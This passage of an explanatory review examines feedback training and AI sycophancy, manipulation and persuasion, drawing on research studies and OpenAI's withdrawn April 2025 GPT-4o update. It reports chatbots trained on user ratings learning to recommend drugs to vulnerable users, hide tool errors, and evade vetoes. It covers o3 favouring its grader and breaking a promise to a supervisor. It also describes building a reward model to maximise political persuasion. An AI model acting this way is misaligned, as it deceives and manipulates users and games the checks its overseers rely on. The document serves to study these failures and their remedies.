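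| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users exploitable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% exploitable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Booking-assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political-questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action-advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

On the tests, the chatbot that manipulated 2% of its users looks the same as the original, and the one that talked people into harmful actions looks slightly better. The tests contain no user profiles, so they don't trigger the targeted behaviour. Their questions are also about quiz answers and poems, whereas the booking chatbot lied about a failed tool.

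When a user with no profile asked about trying methamphetamine, the therapy chatbot advised strongly against it, but it recommended the drug once the team added the trigger, two lines saying that the user depended on the chatbot's guidance. A developer could easily test for this by sending the same message with different profiles and comparing the replies. Choosing which details to vary is harder, since few testers would think of favourite colours. Sampling profiles from the training data would work better, though outside auditors seldom have access to that data.

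### Safety data and vetoes

The first repair mixed standard safety examples into every round of training. The examples came from two public collections, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's SafeRLHF, in which people or models have marked the better of two replies. The repair did little, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. In therapy-talk, it did not reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the test scores to 0.06 and 0.24 for sycophancy and 0.04 for toxicity. The repaired chatbot scored as safer than the original on all three tests, although it was far more harmful.

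The second repair used GPT-4o-mini as a veto. It read the conversations that were about to become training examples and threw out the harmful ones. The researchers tried four versions:

- a general instruction to flag harmful replies
- a long list of principles to check against
- a harm rating from 1 to 5, with a veto above 2
- the general instruction again, but with flagged conversations used as thumbs-down examples instead of discarded

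Vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and none solved the problem. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll describes some reduction in harm in therapy-talk and a fairly small one in booking-assistance.

The vetoes failed in two ways. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the conversations that passed the filter were mostly mild, as intended, but the chatbot still became harmful. Suppose three replies to a smoker all pass the filter, and the user rates a warning 3, a neutral reply 5 and a sympathetic one 7. Training pushes the chatbot toward sympathy, and the chatbot gets no signal to stop at the point where the filter would have removed a reply. Removing the worst examples is therefore not enough if users keep giving higher ratings to the slightly worse replies that remain. After veto training, a truck driver asked the chatbot whether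 smoking might be a necessary tool for the job, and it said yes.

In booking-assistance and action-advice, the filter did not detect the harm. It had access to the tool's error messages, and its instructions defined hiding an error from the user as deception. This stopped the chatbot from claiming bookings it had not made, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. When the tool failed, the chatbot agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning the error. The user would eventually have found out about a fake booking, but may never suspect that the chatbot was hiding an error. Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because the incentive remains after each fix and the behaviour returns in a form that is harder to detect.

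Having the chatbot write out its reasoning before each reply did not help much either. In that reasoning, it nearly always defended the harmful advice as good for the user, even while planning to leave out the risks. In one extreme test, the profile stated that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, and only one reply in 20 advised against taking it. A monitor checking the reasoning for hostile intentions would have found mostly kind ones. However, the prompt pressed the chatbot to keep explaining its motives, so it may have invented some of these explanations.

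All these repairs left the reward alone, whereas a path-specific objective would change the reward itself.

### Whether real people are as easy to exploit

The simulated users may have been much easier to exploit than real people. The researchers wrote prompts in which exploitable therapy users wanted validation and booking users disliked errors. The booking tool always failed, and simulated users always felt good after making harmful choices. The same Llama model also played both chatbot and user in three environments, and a model may be unusually good at pleasing a copy of itself. This overlap cannot explain all the results, because the Gemma chatbots learned the same habits and the action-advice environment used a different user model.

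Williams and colleagues accept that their setup is partly unrealistic, but argue that only a small minority of real users would have to behave like the simulated ones for the problem to arise. This is a good answer to the objection that most people are more sensible than the simulated users. Some people surely do reward a chatbot for telling them what they want to hear, and no user can take into account an error message they never saw. The argument is weaker on how large the effect would be. Real users rate few replies, and some come back angry when they find that the chatbot never booked their table. Companies also combine user ratings with other signals, as OpenAI did in the ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025, whereas the experiments trained almost entirely on user ratings.

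The researchers also cite an experiment by Jiaxin Wen and others (2024), in which training on human feedback taught models to convince real annotators that wrong answers were right. The researchers expect users to be easier to exploit than annotators, because a chatbot usually has no information about the annotator. That is plausible for targeting, but users could be harder to exploit through lower-stakes errors, since they know their own situation and annotators do not.

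Finally, they observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. This fits their account, but a handful of cases cannot show whether the cause was optimising for feedback or something else about those products. Overall, the study is strong evidence about what training does with exploitable feedback, but weak evidence about how much feedback of that kind real users give.

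### Rating advice after its consequences

A chat model that lies about a restaurant booking gets a good rating only because the user rates it before reaching the restaurant. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting the rating afterwards. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, simulates them.

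The experiments used three advice tasks: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing a course. In the shopping task, a customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses between three products or buys nothing. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. With ordinary feedback, the customer rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation. With hindsight feedback, the customer first makes a choice and learns the outcome from a world model (a model that predicts what happens next), then rates the chatbot. Llama-3.1-70B played both the customer and the world model.

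The researchers also calculated how well each customer actually did, which they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying one that meets it scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who pays £1,000 when £800 would have been enough scores 0.8.

In simplified notation, the two kinds of feedback estimate

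- immediate: E[ *U*(*s*) ], with *s* drawn from what the customer believes after the conversation
- hindsight: E[ *U*(*s*) ], with *s* drawn from what the world model predicts

where *s* is the state of the world and *U* is utility. Suppose no television in the shop has 8K, but the chatbot says that one does, and the customer is now 90% sure of it. If the customer expects a score of 0.8 when the claim is true, the purchase looks worth 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62, which beats the 0 from an honest reply and no purchase. In hindsight, the purchase scores −1 and honesty wins. The chatbot's words can still affect the rating by changing what the customer buys, but no longer by changing what the customer expects. In this respect the method resembles a path-specific objective.

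If the world model never reads the conversation, nothing the chatbot says can affect the world model's predictions, so the world model's mistakes don't give the chatbot a reason to lie.

With immediate feedback in the shopping task, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell, ending below zero, which means the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight feedback, both rose, and utility ended above zero. When a customer asked for an 8K television and none of the three options had 8K, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two did, while the one trained on hindsight feedback said that none did. The restaurant and course tasks showed the same pattern. Although trained only on shopping, the hindsight chatbot also did better on general tests of truthfulness and sycophancy. In an online study with real participants, hindsight training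 improved both their satisfaction and the quality of their decisions.

These results are encouraging for such a simple change, but the tasks suit the method unusually well, because a buyer finds out within a day whether a television has 8K. The transplant patient's case is harder. That patient also rated the chatbot after acting on its advice, but the ratings were good because the harm had not yet occurred. If the simulation ends too early, training can reward the harmful advice it is meant to discourage, so someone has to decide how far ahead to simulate. A model that predicts the course of a television purchase may also be poor at predicting the course of an addiction.

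The method also corrects only false beliefs, not changed standards. Liang and colleagues assume that the customer's preferences stay fixed. Bob would look back on the conversation with approval after being converted to conspiracy theories. Delayed ratings look like a better choice than instant ones for shopping, bookings and most financial advice, where people's goals are fairly stable and the outcomes are easy to check.

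### Models that side with the grader

In these experiments, the users who rated the chatbot were also the ones it was meant to help. Much of today's reinforcement learning instead uses an automated grader, such as a program that checks whether code passes its tests. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model does what the grader rewards or what its users want when it believes the two differ.

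Someone who simply watched the model could not tell, because a model that serves users and a model that serves the grader behave identically while the two agree. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore made them disagree. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy read the reverse. If *f* is a style, such as double quotation marks, the measure is

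rate of *f* when the grader wants it and users don't − rate of *f* when users want it and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the team trained models to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, although a model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the versions sided with the grader over users, and more so as training went on. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more responsive to any preference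 it read about.

In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then needed the tool to finish the job.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Here the documents put the grader in conflict with OpenAI's leadership, so the result does not show the model betraying users. The evidence on users involves quotation marks and loops, which harm nobody, and comes from unreleased versions of o3. Safety training might have changed the result.

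The findings are still relevant to the failed vetoes. A model that adapts to whatever its grader rewards will flatter users when it is graded on their clicks and ignore them when it is graded by a test suite. If a developer adds a judge to catch manipulation, the judge becomes another grader, and the model may learn what the judge notices instead of learning to stop manipulating. The late version of o3 broke its promise only 9% of the time when it expected honesty to be rewarded, so a good test score could likewise reflect what a model expects to be rewarded. Researchers could use the same method to study influence directly. They could teach one copy of a chat model that graders reward flattery while users dislike it, teach another copy the reverse, and count how often each one flatters.

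## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people and agreed with them too much. The company published two accounts of what went wrong, a short one that week and a longer one on 2 May.

The update changed GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI rolled out the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. It monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

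In the longer account, OpenAI wrote that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI gave no examples or counts in either account, so it is unclear how many people received such replies or acted on them.

### How several harmless changes added up

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not say what the primary signal measured.

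For example, suppose, with invented numbers, that the old training scored a candid reply 0.20 points higher than a flattering one, and that three changes each cut that lead by 0.08 points. After any one change, the candid reply still leads by 0.12 points, so testing that change alone reveals no problem. Together, the three changes put the flattering reply 0.04 points ahead, and training starts to favour it.

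OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish how much each change contributed. The thumbs signal is a plausible cause, since chatbots trained almost entirely on simulated users' approval became far more harmful, but in ChatGPT it was one signal among several. OpenAI could measure the signal's contribution by retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time.

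OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, which was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. This could help if people tire of flattery or regret following the model's advice. But it could also reward the model for making users easier to satisfy, the same risk that arises with recommender systems trained to maximize long-term results.

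### Memory makes many models more agreeable

ChatGPT's memory feature carries information about a user from one conversation to the next. OpenAI wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later experiments found large effects in several models from different companies.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) draws on the conversations of 38 students who used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each model answered without context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a short memory profile distilled from that history. The researchers counted a reply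 as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
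| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

A profile contains less information than the history it is drawn from, yet it had a much larger effect in three models. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise that came with the profile may matter more than what the model knows about the user. Llama also became 15 points more sycophantic after long conversations unrelated to the user, so length alone may account for part of the effect.

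In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model answered correctly without context and counted how often it switched to the user's wrong answer when the user had expressed that mistaken belief in an earlier conversation. When GPT-5.2 could read the whole earlier conversation, it switched on 5.7% of moral questions. With three commercial memory systems, it switched on 41.2%, 34.3% and 18.1%. On science and medical questions, the rate rose much less, from 1.1% to at most 3.7%. A model may treat a stored moral principle as the standard the user wants it to apply, which could explain some of this difference.

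The main cause seems to be that the memory systems save short snippets of what the user said and can lose the assistant's corrections. With one system, Mem0, the rate was about the same whether the assistant had supported the mistaken user (43.7%) or argued back (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% when the user had admitted the mistake. Models also deferred to stored beliefs that were true, so the same memory systems corrected 72–87% of initially wrong moral answers when the user had been right.

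Designers can reduce this without giving up memory. Bensal and colleagues found that saving the assistant's side of the conversation, or summarising the whole exchange, substantially lowered sycophancy and did not worsen factual recall.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 combinations of stored memories and neutral questions. The median model gave a sycophantic answer on 97% of them. But the researchers had searched for combinations that made models fail, so the result shows that stored beliefs can sway nearly any model, not that they usually do. None of these experiments used the withdrawn version of GPT-4o, so they cannot show how much memory contributed to the incident, but they do show that developers should test models with memory switched on.

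### Why the release tests approved the update

Results from OpenAI's automated tests of areas such as maths, coding and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users. Nothing in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Researchers at the company were also studying emotional reliance and how models mirror users, but the release process did not yet include their work.

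The expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, came closest to noticing the problem. Some said this model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

The update also did well in an A/B test, in which a company gives some users a new version and compares their responses with those of people using the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two side-by-side answers people preferred, and how they used the product. With random assignment, such a test reliably shows whether a new version makes users click thumbs-up more often, but it cannot show whether the advice was good for them. The test was also a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of clicks as the new reward signal.

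Removing the clicks from training would not have solved this completely, because releasing whichever version users like best can also select for flattery.

OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions should outweigh good test results. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call". The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, because a company that stopped every release over vague unease would also stop many good ones. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch, rather than cancelling it, and tested whether the unease was justified. For example, staff could have described the same quarrel from each person's side and checked whether the model's replies sided with each person in turn.

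### How flattering advice changes decisions

Users' approval is a limited safeguard because they can't reliably recognise bad advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that people preferred flattering advice even though it made them less willing to repair a conflict.

Researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed users' past or planned actions. On general advice questions, the models did so 48% more often than people. On 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. In an example from The Decoder, someone asked whether it was wrong to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o praised their intention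 to clean up and blamed the park.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being a person whom readers had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how the endorsing version changed people's answers compared with the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

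| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Among those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

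People nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. If a company had run the third experiment as an A/B test and looked only at ratings and return visits, it would have released the flattering model.

Changing the tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Removing the gushing compliments but keeping the endorsement would therefore fix the most visible part of the problem but little of the harm. Models often endorse people in sober language. Stanford (2026) gives the example of a user who had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model replied that these actions seemed "to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. Participants apparently could not tell when a model was being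 overly agreeable, and those who saw the adviser as more objective were influenced more strongly.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. The team found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval, which makes such a condition hard to design. The main results are intentions that participants reported straight after one conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. In the live chats, some people may have been right about their conflict, so feeling more certain was not necessarily a mistake. The effect was smallest in the live chats, which were also the closest to ordinary use.

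In July 2026, *Science* published an exchange about how to calibrate these comparisons. In his letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng accepts that the experiments establish a causal effect but questions how Cheng's team interpreted some results. His main objection, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), is that online commenters may be a poor standard because people also flatter each other in real life. Meng adds that less sycophancy could make a chatbot seem less empathetic and less useful.

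Cheng's team replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right human baseline depends on the AI's role, since an editor, a friend and a neutral adviser should not all agree with someone equally often. The team had compared models with outsiders who had no stake in the conflict, and judgments from paid online workers gave similar results. They left open whether a comparison with the user's friends would make the gap between models and humans larger or smaller.

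Meng's objection weakens the claim that models are much more sycophantic than people, because a friend might well have excused the rubbish on the tree. The objection does not affect the three experiments in the same way, since they compared two versions of a reply with each other.

### Ratings from real conversations

Real user ratings show the same conflict between approval and good advice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, used automated tools to identify which of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude could disempower a person by distorting their beliefs, replacing their value judgments or leading them to act against their values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. It came mostly from Claude validating what users already believed, and seldom from invented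 facts. In some cases, Claude told people that everyday coincidences confirmed a conspiracy against them.

The researchers also studied more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average. The ratings differed in the smaller group where there were signs that harm had actually occurred:

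- When users had adopted a false belief, ratings were still above average.
- When users had acted against their values, for example by sending a message that Claude had written and then regretting it, ratings were well below average.

Asking for ratings later could therefore identify advice that people come to regret, but not false beliefs that they still hold. The study cannot show that disempowering replies caused the higher ratings, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

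Sharma and colleagues then checked whether Anthropic's training signal would correct the problem. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a reward model to pick the best answer. Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It barely changed the rate of disempowering answers, so it neither shared the bias of raw user ratings nor counteracted it. If OpenAI's primary signal was similarly neutral, adding thumbs data could easily have made training favour disempowering answers. The prompts were artificial and the automated grader was noisy, so this evidence is only suggestive.

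### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In the longer account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its automated and A/B tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even small updates. In the earlier account, OpenAI had also said it planned to use new training methods and offer a choice of default personalities.

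OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety testing published that August, shows that the company acted on some of this. OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use, and used the score as a reward signal in training. It noted that system prompts, which it had used first in April, have less effect than post-training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its reasoning model.

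OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests and found it 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with GPT-4o. Adding this measure is probably the most useful change, because A/B tests had misled the company in April and now tracked the model's behaviour as well as users' approval.

Models trained against a sycophancy score may learn to flatter in ways people do not notice. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, raises this concern, though it accepts that reducing obvious flattery is a large improvement for now. The concern is reasonable because models can learn what a grader rewards, and people already struggle to recognise sober endorsement as flattery. OpenAI does not say in the card whether it used the same grader for training and for measuring the improvement. If it did, the measured drop in sycophancy could be larger than the real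 one.

Jain's experiment offers a partial outside check. GPT-5.1 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4.1 Mini, and memory did not make it significantly more sycophantic. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to the new training, and GPT-5.1's sycophancy rate of 41% is still high.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. The 2026 system card for *GPT-5.5 Instant* reports a slight decline in performance on the fixed tests, which was not statistically significant. Staff also reviewed safety during online experiments and saw no increase in undesirable replies about emotional reliance. OpenAI planned to investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an emotional-reliance test for users under 18, on which the model did better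 than its predecessor.

The promise to block launches is harder to check because the GPT-5 card gives sycophancy scores but not the score at which OpenAI would have held the model back. OpenAI also had good test results in April 2025. The promise matters most when a model is popular with users but fails a behaviour test. If OpenAI published a limit before testing began, outsiders could see whether it kept to it.

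## Which development choices made chatbots more persuasive

The withdrawn ChatGPT update combined several changes. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) varied development choices like these separately and measured how much each one changed people's opinions.

Researchers ran three experiments in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025, with 19 language models and 707 political issues. In total, 42,357 different people took part, some more than once, which brings the participant count to 76,977. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for one side. Participants could leave after two exchanges but averaged seven, over about nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A chatbot's effect is the average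 final rating among the people who talked to it, minus the average in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Averaged across conditions, the chatbots moved opinions by 9.4 points.

### A reward model for persuasion

The reward models described so far predict approval. Hackenburg and colleagues built one that predicts belief change:

1. They collected 56,283 persuasive conversations with GPT-4o, along with the opinions people gave before and after.
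2. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to any point and predict how persuasive it would turn out to be.
3. At each turn of a new conversation, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies (20 in the last experiment).
4. The reward model scored every draft, and the software sent the person only the highest-scoring one.

All of the added persuasion comes from keeping only the draft that the reward model scores highest, because this process does not train the chatbot. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 drafts scores about 1.6 standard deviations above the average draft, and the best of 20 about 1.9. Going from 12 drafts to 20 therefore adds little, but doubling the spread of the scores doubles the gain from picking the best draft.

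The team compared this with supervised fine-tuning, which trained the chatbot to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. They tried both methods on two open Llama models, one small and one large. The reward model added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3, while fine-tuning added 0.26, which could easily be chance. A likely reason is that some conversations succeed because the person was easy to persuade, and imitation copies whatever the chatbot happened to say to them. The reward model instead compares different replies to the same person at the same point in the conversation.

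The reward model raised the small Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain was much smaller for models that companies had already post-trained, averaging 0.63 points on a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent drafts, leaving the reward model less to choose between.

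A smaller trial found the opposite ranking. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. Fine-tuning a small Llama on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, and further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added only 0.03. This is weak evidence against the reward model, because the further training altered the model instead of choosing among its drafts, and participants read texts rather than having a conversation. Each condition had only about 167 people, too few to rule out a moderate gain from the further training. The baseline was also unusual, because the researchers had first trained the model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing to write persuasive texts.

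### The other choices on the same scale

| Choice | Effect without it, in points | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | +3.60 |
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 8.62 | +3.50 |
| Persuasion reward model (open models) | 7.3 | +2.32 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 8.34 | +2.26 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 10.6 | +1.59 |
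| Giving the chatbot personal information | 8.5 | +0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size and to differ only in their post-training. Outsiders cannot see what OpenAI changed, and the company may not have been trying to make the model more persuasive. (The 3.50 difference comes from comparing the versions directly; it is 3.14 when each is measured against the control group.) The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, even though they took an estimated 5 and 12 times as much computing power to train, respectively.

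Larger models were still more persuasive. The models ranged from one small enough to run on a laptop to Grok-3, which took about 64,000 times as much computing power to train. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, that range is worth about 7.6 points, more than anything else in the table. The case for post-training is strongest among the largest models, where another tenfold increase is very expensive and a new round of post-training is routine. Among company models alone, there was no reliable benefit from size, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a gain of 1.59 points per tenfold increase.

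Conversation persuaded people more than a static message did, which fits the earlier finding that closed-loop systems steer people better than fixed plans do. This does not prove that responding to the person caused the difference, because a conversation of seven exchanges also contains far more argument than a 200-word message.

A month after two sets of conversations with GPT-4o, 36% and 42% of the original persuasive effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models against human persuaders, had a longer follow-up and found that the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The remaining effect is small, but it came from one conversation, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain or compound it.

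### Why personal data added so little

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising arguments. They put the person's initial rating and written reasons into the prompt, fine-tuned models on conversations that came with personal details, and gave such details to the reward model. The details included age, gender, education, party and political knowledge. No method increased persuasion by more than one point.

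Tailoring helps only if different people respond to different arguments. Suppose, in an invented example, that an argument about cost moves half the public by 10 points and the other half by 8, and an argument about fairness does the reverse. A chatbot that uses one argument on everyone moves people by 9 points on average, and one that always picks the better argument moves them by 10, a gain of 1 point. The actual gain of 0.43 points suggests that people's responses differ less than in this example, or that the chatbots tailored badly. The comparison chatbots could also read what people wrote during the conversation and answer their objections, so the result measures only what a profile adds to a conversation, not the full effect of adapting to a person.

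Most studies that found larger effects tested something different. In an experiment by Salvi and others (2025), which Dalmiere and colleagues summarise, 900 people debated with GPT-4 or with another person. When GPT-4 had personal information, its odds of persuading someone were 81.2% higher than those of human debaters without such information, enough to raise a 50% chance to 64%. The figure therefore combines the effect of personal data with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4.

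Matz and others (2024) compared personalised messages with generic ones in four studies with 1,788 people. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), they matched messages to people's psychological profiles and measured how persuasive people found them, along with outcomes such as willingness to pay or donate. Perceived persuasiveness is a poor measure of opinion change. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) note in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that the two rarely correlate. Willingness to pay is a better measure, but it concerns products more than politics.

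The contents of the profile may also matter. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) argues that personalisation needs richer psychological information, such as personality traits or moral values. Hackenburg's profiles did not include personality but did include people's own reasons for their view, which would presumably be more useful in an argument.

Some of the larger effects of personalisation may also come from comparing personalised messages with mismatched ones instead of generic ones. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which people rated political adverts that matched their personality as more persuasive than mismatched ones. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals written for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic appeals, while correctly personalised appeals beat generic ones in only one of two studies. Matched messages can therefore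 do much better than mismatched ones even if they are no more persuasive than a good generic message.

The evidence suggests that personal data makes a political argument only slightly more persuasive in a single conversation. This evidence is less informative about shopping, long relationships with a companion app, or flattery, where stored memories have had much larger effects.

### Why more facts persuade

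Every chatbot in Hackenburg's experiments followed one of eight prompts. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible, and others added a strategy, such as storytelling or appealing to the person's moral values. The information prompt, which asked for plenty of facts and evidence, was the most successful. It moved opinions by 10.60 points, against 8.34 for the basic prompt. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic prompt, as did deep canvassing, in which the chatbot draws out the person's views at length before arguing.

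The researchers used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in each conversation. With the information prompt, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between all the conditions in the experiments.

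The number of claims leaves much of the persuasive effect unexplained. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 of its 2.32-point effect, so the rest must come from something else. The researchers also assigned prompts at random, not numbers of claims, so the information prompt may persuade partly through other changes in what the chatbot writes.

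Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested quantity more directly by making the AI write shorter, slower replies. Their unrestricted models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly. The restricted ones wrote about 55 words and took 92 seconds, like the champion debaters they were competing against. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation, reduced the persuasive effect by 4.2 points, and eliminated the models' advantage over coached debaters. Participants also rated the restricted models' arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, while their ratings of feeling understood fell only about half as much. This is good evidence that a high volume of text gives AI its advantage, although the restriction changed length, speed and number of claims together.

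Prompting a chatbot to give more facts is a less dependable method. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the same information prompt to seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people and found no overall benefit. The table shows results from their second experiment, in which chatbots argued against people's existing views on immigration or the minimum wage. The figures show how many percentage points each chatbot added to the share of people agreeing with its side, so they are not comparable with Hackenburg's.

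| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

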